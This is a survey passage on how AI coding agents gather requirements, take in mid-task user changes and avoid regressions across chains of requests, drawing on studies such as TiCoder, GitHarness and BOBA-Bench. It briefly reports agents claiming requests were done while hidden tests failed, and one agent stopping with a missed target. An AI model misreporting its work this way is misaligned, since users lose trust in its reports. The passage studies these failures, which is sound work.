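Making several designs before hearing any criticism also seems to help the designer. In *Parallel Prototyping Leads to Better Design Results, More Divergence, and Increased Self-Efficacy*, Dow, Glassco and colleagues (2010) asked 33 people, none of them professional designers, to make a banner advertisement for a magazine. Everyone made five prototypes and a final version, with equal working time and amounts of criticism. The serial group received criticism after each prototype. The parallel group made three before receiving any, then two more. The researchers ran the final advertisements on the social network MySpace for 15 days.

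| Measure | Parallel | Serial |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks per million showings | 445 | 398 |
| Rating by clients and advertising professionals (out of 50) | 24.4 | 21.7 |
| Similarity among one person's advertisements (higher means more alike) | 2.78 | 3.25 |
| Gain in confidence (scale of 20) | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| People who described the criticism as negative | 0 of 16 | 8 of 17 |

Dow and colleagues found all of these differences statistically significant, but the clicks are the weakest evidence. There were only 501, and in a simple comparison of the two groups' totals, a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in five. The difference was clearer in the first five days, when MySpace showed both groups' advertisements about equally often and they received 44 and 26 clicks.

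One participant in the serial group described finding a good idea and then refining it with each round of feedback, without changing the basic idea. *Comparing parallel and iterative prototyping strategies during engineering design* also found better results and wider exploration with parallel prototypes, although participants seemed largely unaware of the benefits.

An agent has no confidence to protect, but it can get stuck on its first idea if it keeps revising one page. These experiments support making several different drafts before asking for comments. They don't show that choosing among drafts helps a client state what she wants better, because the participants in Dow and colleagues' study were designers and those in Tohidi and colleagues' study had no product of their own to specify.

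### Examples and tests instead of whole drafts

The agent can show the user small examples of its behaviour so that she doesn't have to read whole drafts. Li and colleagues tested a version of this, which they called generative active task elicitation, with 388 participants. The tasks concerned e-mail addresses, online articles or the ethics of stealing bread. Some participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences or labelled existing articles. Others spent up to five minutes with OpenAI's GPT-4, which gave them examples to judge, yes-or-no questions or open questions. GPT-4 then predicted each participant's answers to new cases.

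In 6 of 10 comparisons, GPT-4 predicted better after such a conversation than from a written paragraph. Yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than the paragraph on every topic, though the difference was not always reliable. For e-mail addresses, only the examples led to reliably better predictions than having no information about the person. The written paragraphs led to slightly worse predictions than having no information, perhaps by chance or because of rules like the one about .com.

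In programming, an example can be a test, which pairs an input with an expected result. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) used this idea in TiCoder, a tool that writes several programs from one request, runs them on the same inputs and asks the user about an input for which their results differ. It then discards the programs that conflict with the user's answer. With simulated users, the first answer produced 60 percent of the improvement that five answers produced on one set of problems, and 46 percent on another.

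TiCoder counts how many programs pass each test and how many fail, then scores the test by dividing the smaller count by the larger. If two of five programs pass and three fail, the test scores 2 ÷ 3 = 0.67. If only one passes, it scores 0.25. If all five agree, it scores zero, because the user's answer wouldn't help the agent choose between them.

In *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) tested the tool on 15 programmers, most of them from universities. Each of three short tasks came with four faulty programs written by GPT-3.5 and a correct one added by the researchers. When participants had only the five programs, they gave the right answer 40 percent of the time. When they first judged two tests as right or wrong, and the tool discarded the programs that conflicted with their judgment, they gave the right answer 84 percent of the time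 and reported less mental effort. The tool still left them three or four programs, so having fewer to guess from explains little of the gain. When they had to supply the expected result themselves, they were right 64 percent of the time, which was not reliably better than 40 percent.

One task was to find the smallest number missing from a list, counting from zero. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, everyone who saw the proposed answer 0 accepted it. Of those who had to fill in the answer, half wrote 3. Recognising a correct result was easier than producing one, but Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might also have accepted a wrong 3 if the tool had proposed it. When a user answers wrongly, TiCoder discards the correct program, so Fakhoury and colleagues want users to be able to skip a test.

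*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) extends the approach to coding agents, which write code faster than people can review it. It suggests testing the cases where programs written by different models or agents would behave differently. For example, a request for the elements that two lists share doesn't specify whether an element that occurs twice in both should appear twice in the result, but a single test can. The booking agent could similarly ask, "A patient cancels at 8:50. Can someone else book the 9:00 slot?" The manager can answer without seeing any code. However, most of the evidence comes from short, self-contained programs, and Lahiri lists larger ones among the open problems.

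### Coding agents that make several attempts

Agents can now produce whole drafts easily, but repeated attempts by one model tend to look alike. *Enabling Creative Exploration for Vibe Design Agents* (Zhang, Bui and colleagues, 2026) measured this at Google Labs with 83 short requests for web and phone screens. The agent could choose from three visual themes, and it chose the same one in all five attempts at the same request.

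They then had the model propose a safe, a refined and an experimental theme, each with a weight p for how typical it was. A separate program picked theme k with probability

q(k) = p(k)^(1/τ) ÷ Σ p(i)^(1/τ)

A higher τ makes unusual themes more likely. Setting τ to 2 changes weights of 70, 20 and 10 percent to probabilities of about 52, 28 and 20 percent. At that setting, five attempts covered an average of 2.87 themes. A model acting as judge chose the varied screens in 38.8 percent of comparisons and the usual ones in 35.3 percent, and the rest were mostly ties.

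The researchers also ran a trial on a design platform, covering 3.39 million tasks. Users asked for corrections in 38.05 percent of labelled conversations with varied themes and pictures, compared with 37.91 percent without, so the variety did little harm. But each request still produced only one design direction, so the trial did not test the effect of letting users choose among several.

Screens with different themes often shared the same underlying structure. For example, three booking pages could use different fonts but all make patients choose a doctor first. An agent therefore has to deliberately vary what the user hasn't decided and check that the drafts differ on that point.

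*SWE-Trail* (2026) includes such a check in a system that collects training data for coding agents. At certain points in a task, the system samples several possible next steps and groups equivalent ones. It keeps the default step and at most one alternative, then runs both for the same short distance in separate copies of the project. No user is involved, but an agent could use the same method to prepare two drafts from one starting point, so the manager could compare the effects of a single decision.

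Using several models is another way to get variety. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), five agent systems running various models wrote 69 versions of a program from one specification. The specification came from John Knight and Nancy Leveson's 1980s experiment, in which programs written independently by different people failed on the same inputs more often than they would by chance. Different models may also misread a request in the same way, so agreement among their drafts is weak evidence that they have understood the user.

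An agent can also learn which drafts are worth showing. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) gives a model a user's earlier choices between pairs of screens and has it predict her next choice. If such predictions are accurate, the agent can show her only the pairs where it can't predict her choice.

### What the user pays for several drafts

An agent can make ten booking pages while the manager sees a patient, but she still has to look at all ten. If she doesn't, the agent may assume she rejected pages she never opened. In Fakhoury and colleagues' study, two participants who picked the wrong program had guessed which of the five was right and then tested only some of them. Two or three drafts with a short list of their differences are probably enough for most decisions.

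A single polished draft can also lead the user to accept choices that nobody made deliberately. *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding* (2026) describes how a model fills in the layout, colours and content that a short request leaves open, after which the user compares the page with an abstract picture in her mind. If that picture is vague, the first page can anchor her and may even shape what she goes on to want. Rough drafts make it clearer that the design is still open. They may also be good enough, since earlier studies cited by Tohidi and colleagues got comparable usability findings from rough and finished prototypes. People interviewed about AI coding tools in *Vibe Coding in Product Teams* (2025) valued the tools more for quick, functioning prototypes than for polished visuals.

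People can also keep using a working draft that they should have thrown away. According to *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy intended "vibe coding", in which the developer accepts a model's code without reading it, for throwaway prototypes. The term soon spread far beyond them. The manager may want to put a draft online the same evening because it looks finished, although the agent skipped everything she couldn't see. To prevent this, the agent can use invented patients in its drafts and keep the drafts disconnected from the clinic's real calendar.

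### Which requirements a draft brings out

A draft works best when the decision is the user's to make and she can see its consequence within a few minutes.

| Requirement for the booking page | What the manager can learn from a draft | What the agent needs besides |
|---|---|---|
| Layout and wording | Nearly everything | Little |
| Order of the booking steps | How it feels to book, if she tries it herself | A trial with real patients |
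| Unusual cases, such as a late cancellation | Only the cases she happens to try | Examples for her to judge |
| Protection of patients' data | Almost nothing, since a safe page and an unsafe one can look identical | A security review |
| Hundreds of patients booking at once | Nothing, since she is the only visitor | A stated number and a load test |
| Legal duties | Whether a consent box exists, but not whether it satisfies the law | Legal advice |

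Choosing between drafts could even mislead her about the last three. She may prefer a page without a login because it is quicker to use, even though the missing login makes it unsafe.

Examples can reveal part of a hidden requirement. If the agent asks what a former receptionist should see when she logs in with her old password, the manager will know the answer. But that answer covers only one case, and a general rule can have gaps that even experts overlook. Lahiri describes a formal rule for finding the elements that two lists share. Expert reviewers had rated it as strong, but a program that always returned an empty list would have satisfied it.

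## How an agent updates its goal when the user changes it

An agent has to fit a new requirement into existing work, whether the requirement comes from a question, a draft or the user's second thoughts. When the clinic manager asks for twenty-minute slots instead of half-hour ones, the agent has to record the new length and revise any work that relied on the old one.

| Step | What the agent does for the booking page | What can go wrong |
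|---|---|---|
| Recognise the change | Reads her remark as a revision | It looks for a bug in code that met the old requirement |
| Revise the record | Writes "slots last twenty minutes" into the specification | The new length exists only in the chat, and a later summary drops it |
| Mark what the change supersedes | Notes that this replaces the half-hour slots | Both lengths stay in the record, and the agent may follow either |
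| Find the work that depended on the old requirement | Lists the database, the calendar, the reminders and the tests | The reminders still tell patients to expect half an hour |
| Redo only that work | Alters those four parts | It rebuilds the whole page and loses a form she had approved |
| Check the rest | Makes a test booking from start to finish | Nobody notices that the confirmation e-mail has stopped |

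An agent can understand a change and still fail to update work that depended on the old requirement. Zou and colleagues describe an agent that was comparing walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University on a map website. It had already entered a starting point and requested the route when the user added that the trip should start at Randyland, an attraction in Pittsburgh. In a failed run, the agent left the old starting point in the form, so it reported times for the wrong trip. In a successful run, the agent corrected the form and had the site recalculate the route before answering.

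### How a message reaches a working agent

An agent works in rounds. The harness sends the model the conversation so far, the model replies with an action such as running a test, and the harness carries it out and sends back the result. A turn can contain many rounds. If the user writes during a turn, the harness can queue the message until the turn ends or pass it to the model between two rounds. Several makers of coding agents call the second option steering.

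*Steering and queueing*, part of GitHub's documentation for building on its Copilot agent, gives the example of a developer who asks for a login system that uses sessions and then writes, "Actually, use JWT tokens instead of sessions". The software holds this message and inserts it just before the next request to the model. If the agent has just started a ten-minute test, the message would have to wait until the test finishes, though GitHub describes the agent as seeing it "in real time".

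Other products work similarly. In the coding tool Kiro, a steering message arrives at the next safe point and doesn't interrupt an action in progress, according to Kiro's *Queue steering*. OpenClaw's *Queue steering* describes the same limit for OpenClaw, an open-source agent. But OpenClaw has a "Send now" link, which interrupts any running tools that allow it and leaves the rest of the run intact. The model's input then shows that the user interrupted them. Caution about interrupting tools is justified because stopping a change to the clinic's database halfway could leave some appointments on the old schedule and others on the new one.

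Amp's *Steer, Don't Queue* announced that the coding agent Amp now steers by default, meaning that it takes in new messages while it works. This lets it act on feedback sooner and avoid unnecessary checks. A user who wants it to finish first can begin a message with "When done, then". Amp still queues built-in actions such as shipping the code, since people usually want those to wait. OpenClaw also steers by default and has other modes that hold messages until the run ends. In Replit's *Message Queue*, the agent handles queued messages in order after the current turn, but the user can edit, reorder or delete them, or move one into the current turn.

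The choice matters most when a user changes her mind twice. If the manager queues "make it twenty minutes" and then "no, fifteen", an agent that handles the messages one at a time may build a complete twenty-minute calendar before it reads the second. Kiro delivers several steering messages together, which avoids the wasted work if the model treats the later message as replacing the earlier one.

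Zou and colleagues interrupted agents 60 percent of the way through web tasks with a message containing something they needed to succeed. When the message added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 50 percent of the tasks within ten actions of the message and about 55 percent within thirty. The other models' success rates also levelled off after about ten actions, so an agent that hasn't adapted by then probably won't. The researchers compared these runs with runs that never received the message, not with runs that had the full request from the start, so the results don't show how much harm the interruption itself did.

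### Losing track of a conversation

Models can also lose track of a request even when the user doesn't interrupt them or change it. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) divided 600 instructions into pieces, for tasks such as programming, arithmetic and summarising. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per message. Across 15 models, scores were on average 39 percent lower than when the model received the whole instruction at once. When the models got all the pieces together as a list, they kept 95.1 percent of their original performance, so dividing the instructions into pieces caused little of the drop by itself.

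In one of the problems, the model has to work out how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs. He makes 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will answer three hours. After that detail arrives, it should change its answer to five, because Jay gains only 12 snowballs an hour. Models in the study often gave full answers too early and then relied on them too heavily. They also paid too little attention to the middle of the conversation and wrote long replies that introduced more of their own assumptions.

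Laban and Hayashi ran each conversation ten times to separate ability from reliability. They measured ability as a model's 90th-percentile score and unreliability as the gap between its 90th- and 10th-percentile scores. Ability fell by 16 percent while unreliability rose by 112 percent, so the models could often still do the task but did it much less consistently. In a smaller experiment, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became less reliable even when the instruction came in only two pieces.

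These simulated users only disclosed what they had wanted from the beginning. They never revised a requirement or moved to another task.

### Intent as a function with arguments

Tack and colleagues extended the approach to requirements that change. They describe the user's intent at turn t as

I(t) = (f(t), C(t), C_rev(t), y(t))

The function f is what the user wants done, such as building a booking page. The arguments C are the details, including the slot length and opening hours. C_rev is the part of C that the user has revealed, and y is the correct result, which may be a number or a set of tests the finished code has to pass. The agent sees only the messages, so it has to work out f and C from them.

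The model allows three transitions between one turn and the next:

| Transition | Function f | Arguments C | Revealed part C_rev | The manager's remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal | Stays the same | Stay the same | Grows | The clinic closes on Wednesday afternoons |
| Revision | Stays the same | At least one value changes | Keeps the same number of arguments | Slots should last twenty minutes |
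| Switch | Changes | Shared values carry over | Depends on the new task | Write a letter to patients |

Her complaint about the missing e-mail changes none of the four parts, so it fits the definition of a correction. But her request for a slot with any doctor doesn't fit the table, because it adds an argument to C. A reveal leaves C unchanged, and a revision keeps the number of arguments the same. Dropping a requirement doesn't fit either, because it makes the revealed part smaller. The model therefore covers changes among details that existed from the start better than it covers emergent requirements.

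Tack and colleagues built test conversations by working backwards from existing problems. Each conversation ends at the original problem, so its answer key still applies and makes the scoring exact, but only for the final answer. For a revision, GPT-5.1 wrote a wrong value that the user gives early on and later corrects. For a switch, it wrote a related task that the user begins with before switching to the original problem.

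### What each kind of change costs

After six transitions, two of each kind, GPT-5.5 fell from 99.0 to 80.5 percent on grade-school mathematics. The table shows its success rates for different combinations of changes:

| Changes during the conversation | Mathematics | Database queries | Search | Code repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one complete request) | 99.0% | 80.0% | 65.0% | 86.0% |
| Two reveals | 96.0% | 76.0% | 46.0% | 80.0% |
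| Two revisions | 97.0% | 77.0% | 61.0% | 90.0% |
| Two switches | 87.5% | 65.0% | 62.0% | 82.0% |
| Two revisions and two switches | 84.5% | 68.0% | 54.0% | 80.0% |
| Two of each | 80.5% | 71.0% | 57.0% | 80.0% |

Revisions alone had little effect on scores. GPT-5.5 lost 2 to 4 points on three of the tasks and did slightly better on code repair, where 4 points amount to two of the 50 problems. Switches lowered scores most on mathematics and database queries. On search, however, GPT-5.5 lost 19 points after two reveals but only 3 after two switches, which is an exception to Tack and colleagues' claim that the switch is consistently the hardest change. An agent that starts searching with half the clues may settle on the wrong person or place and then have trouble abandoning that answer.

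The researchers also had GPT-5.1 state the user's current goal after each turn of the mathematics conversations. It was right 98 percent of the time with two reveals, 96 percent with two revisions and 82 percent with two switches. Its success rates on the problems themselves were similar, at 97, 96.5 and 87 percent. Much of the drop in mathematics performance may therefore come from answering the wrong question rather than from faulty arithmetic. Models also did worse when further reveals or revisions followed a switch, which required them to combine details from before and after it.

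Three of the nine models scored zero on code repair after six transitions. GPT-5.1 had solved 72 percent of these SWE-bench Verified problems when it received each as a single request, Grok 4.20 had solved 84 percent, and Mistral Large 3 had solved 56 percent. The zeros are poor evidence that the models misunderstood the changes, because several agents, including GPT-5.1, used up their 100 tool calls per turn. Fewer than 4 percent of calls ran or edited code, and the rest looked through files. DeepSeek V3.2, which had 200 calls per turn because it tended to reach the limit, kept its score of 76 percent.

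Reminding the model of the current goal recovers part of the loss. On database queries with two switches, GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 75 percent when every message after the first ended with a restatement of everything the user currently wanted, compared with 80 percent for a single complete request. The test software supplied these restatements, which were always correct, so an agent that writes its own could do worse. Asking the model to list the current conditions itself also helped, but less. Laban and Hayashi had found a similar effect with GPT-4o, whose average on four tasks rose from 59.1 to 76.6 percent when the user repeated all the pieces of the instruction at the end, compared with 93.0 percent for a single full instruction. Repeating the request may not have closed the gap because the model's earlier attempts were still in the conversation.

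### How long an agent takes to change course

*AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) measured how long users waited for an agent to switch to their new goal, which a final score doesn't show. It used 315 simulated customer-service tasks in banking, air travel and retail. Each customer works through a list of goals, for example proving who they are, then reviewing transactions, then disputing one. The customer moves to the next goal after four messages about the same one, after some helpful progress, or when the agent asks whether there is anything else.

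The benchmark counts the turns from this shift to three later events: the agent acknowledges the new goal, uses a tool relevant to it, and achieves it. If the customer changes goals at turn 10 and these events happen at turns 12, 13 and 15, the recovery times are 2, 3 and 5. If an event never happens, its recovery time is infinite.

Rana and colleagues count a shift as "recovered" if the agent acknowledges it and doesn't transfer the customer to a human. The table shows this rate next to a success score, which gives partial credit, and the share of tool calls that were redundant:

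| Domain and model | Shifts recovered | Success score | Redundant calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline: GPT-4o | 92.2% | 59.5% | 13.5% |
| Airline: Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 79.2% | 69.9% | 24.1% |
| Airline: Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.6% | 40.0% | 14.5% |
| Retail: GPT-4o | 88.0% | 50.7% | 89.1% |
| Retail: Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 89.5% | 79.6% | 65.4% |
| Retail: Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.5% | 51.3% | 66.5% |

On the airline tasks, GPT-4o recovered from more shifts than Claude but had a lower success score. A shift counts as recovered even if the agent says "Of course, let's look at your baggage" and then does nothing useful, but a transfer to a human counts against the agent even when it was the right decision. The time an agent takes to make its first relevant tool call and to reach the result is more informative than the recovery rate.

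All three models are now old, so the measure is more useful than their scores. But it works better for conversations about separate goals than for revisions to a single piece of work. For the booking page, it would help to count the turns until no trace of the half-hour slots remains.

### Saving requirements together with the work

Restating the current goal does not change the work already done. *GITHARNESS* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) handles the goal and the work together by saving each state of the requirements with the work done for it. The idea comes from Git, a program that software developers use to store successive versions of a project, return to any of them and continue from there on a separate branch.

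Suppose the booking agent has saved three versions. The first has a calendar with half-hour slots, the second adds weekly repeat appointments for physiotherapy, and the third adds a reminder system built around the repeats. The manager then writes, "Forget the repeat appointments and the reminders, and make the slots twenty minutes." GitHarness would handle this as follows:

1. A language model that serves as the "Git Agent" reads her message and the version history. It can inspect the requirements behind any earlier version.
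2. It writes out everything she currently wants and picks a version to start from. Here it should pick the first, because the later ones consist of features she has dropped.
3. Another component looks at the files in that version and decides whether to modify them or start with an empty workspace. If an old version already meets the requirements, the system returns it unchanged and skips the remaining steps.
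4. An update agent changes the slot length in a copy of the chosen version.
5. If the run ends normally, the system saves the result as a new branch. If it fails, the history stays as it was.

The manager can still return to the repeat appointments later, because the system never overwrites a saved version. This design also allows for emergent requirements and requirements that the user withdraws, both of which Tack and colleagues' transitions leave out.

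Yang and colleagues turned five existing benchmarks into seven-turn conversations and tested two models in three harnesses, for 30 combinations of benchmark, model and harness. GitHarness scored higher than the unmodified harness in all 30. It also matched or beat the best of the other methods, which included starting over after every change, in 28. The table shows the results for the StackPlanner harness with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The figures are percentages of tasks solved, except for research reports, which have a quality score.

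| Task | Unmodified harness | Starting over | GitHarness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 75.0 | 76.0 | 94.0 |
| Database queries | 71.0 | 72.0 | 78.0 |
| Search | 37.0 | 45.0 | 58.0 |
| Code repair | 67.0 | 68.0 | 74.0 |
| Research reports | 47.6 | 46.8 | 50.0 |

In this set-up, GitHarness also used 73.6 percent fewer tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) than the unmodified harness on code repair, and 35.8 percent fewer on database queries. In longer mathematics sessions, which mixed two to four tasks over 30 turns, GitHarness scored 84 percent and the unmodified harness scored 62 percent.

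Much of the benefit depends on choosing the right version. When the system always had to continue from the latest one, its score on code repair fell from 74 to 44 percent and its token use more than tripled. The unmodified harness scored 67 percent, so version tracking hurt performance when the system couldn't return to an earlier version.

Training a small model, Qwen3-8B, to act as the Git Agent raised its results from 51 to 81 percent on mathematics and from 55 to 73 percent on database queries. The reward combined success on the final task with a judge's rating of how well the model tracked the requirements. Compared with rewarding only task success, rewarding only the rating made the model state the requirements more accurately but lowered the score for finished tasks from 70 to 65. Giving the rating a weight of 20 percent improved both the accuracy of the stated requirements and the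 task score.

The conversations were synthetic, and the scores above mostly measure the finished result. They don't directly measure how much of the unaffected work stayed the same along the way. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that restoring a suitable version doesn't guarantee the agent will preserve everything in it, and that ambiguous feedback can lead to the wrong choice of version. Going back to an earlier version also can't undo effects outside the project, such as e-mails already sent to patients.

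### Keeping track of what depends on what

Often there is no convenient earlier version to return to, because the old requirement affected all the later work. The agent then has to find the affected parts in the current project. *StateHarness* (Zou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives a coding agent four written records to help with this. The first holds the current problem and the agent's working explanation of it. The second lists findings, edits, test results and the reasons for decisions. The third notes which parts of the project depend on each other, and the fourth lists approaches that have repeatedly failed.

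The records grow during a long run, so the harness uses fixed rules to condense them into a short working brief with the current problem, recent events and any warnings. Before certain edits, such as deleting a file or changing how other code calls a function, the harness searches the project for places the edit might affect. The agent inspects these places and records what it did about each one. For example, before the agent changes the function that calculates free slots, the search might find the calendar and the receptionist's daily list. The agent could update the calendar immediately and note that the list still needs attention.

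If the agent keeps reading the same file or goes a long time without checking the brief, it gets a reminder. If this continues, the harness starts a separate session that searches the full records for contradictions or forgotten findings and adds a suggestion to the brief. Before finishing, the agent has to return to the original request, the recorded dependencies and any open warnings.

The researchers compared StateHarness with plain Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet 5 in both. One test required successive refactorings, which reorganise code without changing what it does. The agent passed 95.4 percent of the checks on related imports, function calls and documentation with StateHarness, compared with 87.0 percent for plain Claude Code. It also completed 35.3 percent of the full sequences, compared with 29.4 percent. This gain may come from a single sequence, because the percentages are consistent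 with six and five sequences out of 17. On five long terminal tasks, the average score was 0.576 with StateHarness and 0.427 with plain Claude Code.

In a third test, agents fixed a series of bugs in the same project. StateHarness raised the share of bugs fixed from 35.1 to 39.5 percent and reduced leftover inconsistencies from 60 to 43, but regressions rose from 16 to 23. Keeping the records also lengthened the average run from 300 to 383 seconds in the bug test and from 383 to 529 seconds in the refactoring test.

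These tests show that written records can help an agent follow up the consequences of its own edits, which it also has to do after a user changes her mind. But nobody revised a requirement during the tests, so they don't show whether the agent would recognise that a recorded decision, such as the half-hour slots, no longer applies.

An agent can also record a problem without fixing it. In one of the terminal tasks, the agent noted that its data compression had missed the target and that further calibration might be needed, then stopped. In another, the agent noted that its tests covered only 85.9 percent of the code's branches, short of the required 90 percent, but it kept working until they covered 98.6 percent.

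## Keeping earlier work correct as requirements accumulate

Each requirement that the clinic manager adds may lead the agent to break earlier ones, because features share code. Suppose she wants patients to be able to cancel online. The agent rewrites the function that reserves a slot so that it can also free one. The old function also sent the confirmation e-mail, but the new version doesn't. Cancelling works, so the agent reports success, but patients stop getting confirmations.

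Consecutive changes to a codebase usually overlap. *BUILT ON BROKEN ASSUMPTIONS (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) cuts the histories of 140 open-source Python projects into chains of 20 consecutive requests. In 89 percent of cases, the developers' code for one request changed a file that they had also changed for the previous request.

Cumulative tests can catch this damage. After the tenth request, the developer runs the tests for all ten, leaving out any that a later request has made obsolete. If a test passed before the latest change and fails after it, the change caused a regression. If a test for the new request fails, the agent missed part of that request. On the booking page, the test that reserves a slot and checks the inbox would have failed as soon as the agent added cancellations.

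### How small failure rates compound

If an agent misses a requirement or breaks an earlier one in 4 percent of requests, its chance of getting through twenty requests without a failure is 0.96²⁰, or about 44 percent.

| Failure rate per request | No failure in 5 requests | In 10 | In 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 2% | 90% | 82% | 67% |
| 4% | 82% | 66% | 44% |
| 6% | 73% | 54% | 29% |

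For a 90 percent chance of twenty requests without a failure, the rate has to be about 0.5 percent.

Cuadron and Gupta compared this formula with the results of ten models. Among chains with no failure so far, 3 to 6 percent failed at the next request, depending on the model. From these rates, the formula predicted the share of chains without any failure to within 3 percentage points. For Claude Opus 5.5, it predicted 56.8 percent, and the actual figure was 55.7.

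Averaged over the ten models, though, the rate rose from 3.7 percent in the first five requests to 5.3 percent in the last five. The later requests may have been harder, or the growing code may have become harder to change.

### Why multi-round scores are lower

*EVOCODE-BENCH* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares agents that build on their own work with agents that get a correct starting point. The benchmark has 26 programming tasks with 5 to 15 rounds each, for a total of 227 rounds. In the multi-round test, the agent keeps its files and conversation, and cumulative tests run after every round. The run ends at the first failure, and later rounds score zero. Each agent has four attempts and gets credit for a round if any attempt passes it. In the single-round test, the agent has one attempt at each round, starting from a reference solution to the earlier rounds.

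| Agent | Single-round score | Multi-round score | Tasks completed to the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.7 | 54.0 | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.4 | 52.4 | 38.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9 | 44.0 | 34.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 63.9 | 36.2 | 15.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.7 | 13.7 | 11.5% |

For 12 of the 13 agents, the single-round score was 22 to 40 points higher. Shen and colleagues attribute much of this gap to the agents having to build on their own earlier code in later rounds.

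The scoring rule could produce a gap of this size by itself. An agent with a 76.7 percent chance of solving any round, whatever code it starts from, would average only 33 percent in a single attempt at a nine-round task, because it gets no credit for the rounds after its first failure. That 76.7 percent is Opus 4.7's single-round score. If the agent got credit for the best of four independent attempts, it would average 69 percent. Real attempts often fail on the same hard rounds, so extra attempts help less than this calculation assumes. Opus 4.7's score of 54 lies between the two averages.

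The results by round don't show later rounds getting harder either. The average pass rate fell from 46.7 percent in the first round to 21.3 percent in the fifth, but most of that drop came early. Of the agents that passed a task's first round, 78 percent also passed the second, while 93 percent of those that passed the fourth also passed the fifth. The agents that got that far were probably stronger and working on easier tasks, so performance could still decay somewhat in later rounds.

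As further evidence, the paper reports that agents could solve 57 percent of the rounds they had failed in multi-round runs when they started from the reference solution. But the count of failed rounds seems to include many that agents never attempted. It includes 2,931 failures in round 7, while elsewhere the paper reports only 54 runs that reached round 6 and failed it.

### Chains of twenty requests

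Cuadron and Gupta let the agent continue after a failure, as it would without supervision. Their benchmark, BOBA-Bench, has 280 chains of 20 requests each. A language model wrote each request from tests the project's developers had added, and three models checked that the request contained enough information to pass them. The agent starts each request in a new conversation, with the code as it stood after the previous request. It never sees the tests or their results.

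Ten models made eight attempts at each chain. A chain counts as complete if the final code passes all the tests that still apply. The last two columns come from a separate comparison, in which the models received a single request and started from code that had passed all its tests. Either the project's developers or the model itself had written that code.

| Model | Requests completed in chains | Chains completed | Chains without any failure | One request on developers' code | One request on own checked code |
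|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84.0% | 66.7% | 55.8% | 96.5% | 95.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 80.8% | 61.6% | 50.5% | 94.8% | 91.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.2% | 53.2% | 38.7% | 93.2% | 94.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 73.9% | 51.1% | 40.9% | 94.7% | 95.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 68.8% | 44.2% | 33.7% | 95.1% | 94.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66.2% | 39.2% | 27.5% | 94.6% | 91.3% |
| Average of all ten | 74.1% | 51.4% | 39.6% | 94.5% | 93.6% |

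The models completed only 66 to 84 percent of the requests in the chains, although they failed at just 3 to 6 percent of requests while a chain was intact. Completion is lower because the grader also marks a request as incomplete while an earlier requirement remains broken, so one mistake can count against many later requests. Only 8.6 percent of requests introduced a new failure, so roughly two-thirds of the incomplete requests introduced none. Agents repaired some chains before the end, but only 14 to 33 percent of the tests that failed along the way ever passed again.

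Regressions were the most common cause of a chain's first failure, and they mostly broke the agent's own earlier work. In one chain, GPT-5.6 had to extend a feature it had built in request 8, but it was working in a fresh conversation and had no memory of building it. It saw in the project's history that the feature was "only just added in the latest commit" and concluded that it was free to redesign the feature. Two tests from request 8 then failed. A written record of earlier requirements might have prevented this.

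The agents' own tests did little to prevent failures. Agents ran tests before 97 percent of their submissions, but submissions that followed a passing run still failed the hidden tests 8.3 percent of the time, compared with 8.6 percent for all submissions. The agents' tests checked what they had built, which wasn't always what the request asked for.

A second model re-examined the doubtful cases and attributed about one in six of all failures to tests that were stricter than the request or contradicted it, so the true completion rates are probably somewhat higher than the reported ones.

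### Unchecked mistakes as a foundation

The last two columns of the table suggest that agent-written code that has passed its tests is nearly as good a base as human code. Across eleven models, results with agent-written code ranged from 3.6 points worse to 0.8 points better. But the comparison covers only projects where the model had already produced passing code. Each model failed to do so in 40 to 64 of the 140 projects, which may have contained its worst code.

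To measure the effect of a mistake, Cuadron and Gupta took code in which the agent had reported a request as done although the hidden tests failed. They then issued the next request and counted failures of that request's own tests, ignoring any inherited from the mistake:

| Code beneath the next request | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's code, previous request passed | 3.8% | 4.3% | 9.6% |
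| Agent's code, previous request failed unnoticed | 21.8% | 28.5% | 25.0% |
| Developers' code, same requests as in the row above | 13.1% | 13.5% | 5.6% |
| Agent's code, after one message that verification failed and a chance to repair | 15.1% | 17.7% | 18.7% |

Comparing the first two rows exaggerates the harm from a mistake, because the requests that follow a mistake tend to be harder. To correct for this, the third row shows results when the model gets the same requests on correct code. The mistake then accounts for about 9 points with Fable 5, 15 with Astra and 19 with Kimi K3, although the difference for Fable 5 could be due to chance.

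According to the abstract, a repaired mistake no longer hurts later requests. After successful repairs, these three models failed only 3 to 6 percent of the next requests, but this may be partly because the mistakes they could repair came before easier requests. The last row of the table is a fairer test because it includes the failed repairs. In that row, the message lowered the failure rate by 6 to 11 percentage points.

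### What one message from outside adds

When the researchers sent such a message after every failed request, with one chance to repair, the average share of completed chains rose from 51 to 59 percent. The gain ranged from 1 to 22 points across the ten models, and for three of them it could be due to chance. The repairs also introduced regressions, with 3 to 9 percent more of the chains having one at some point.

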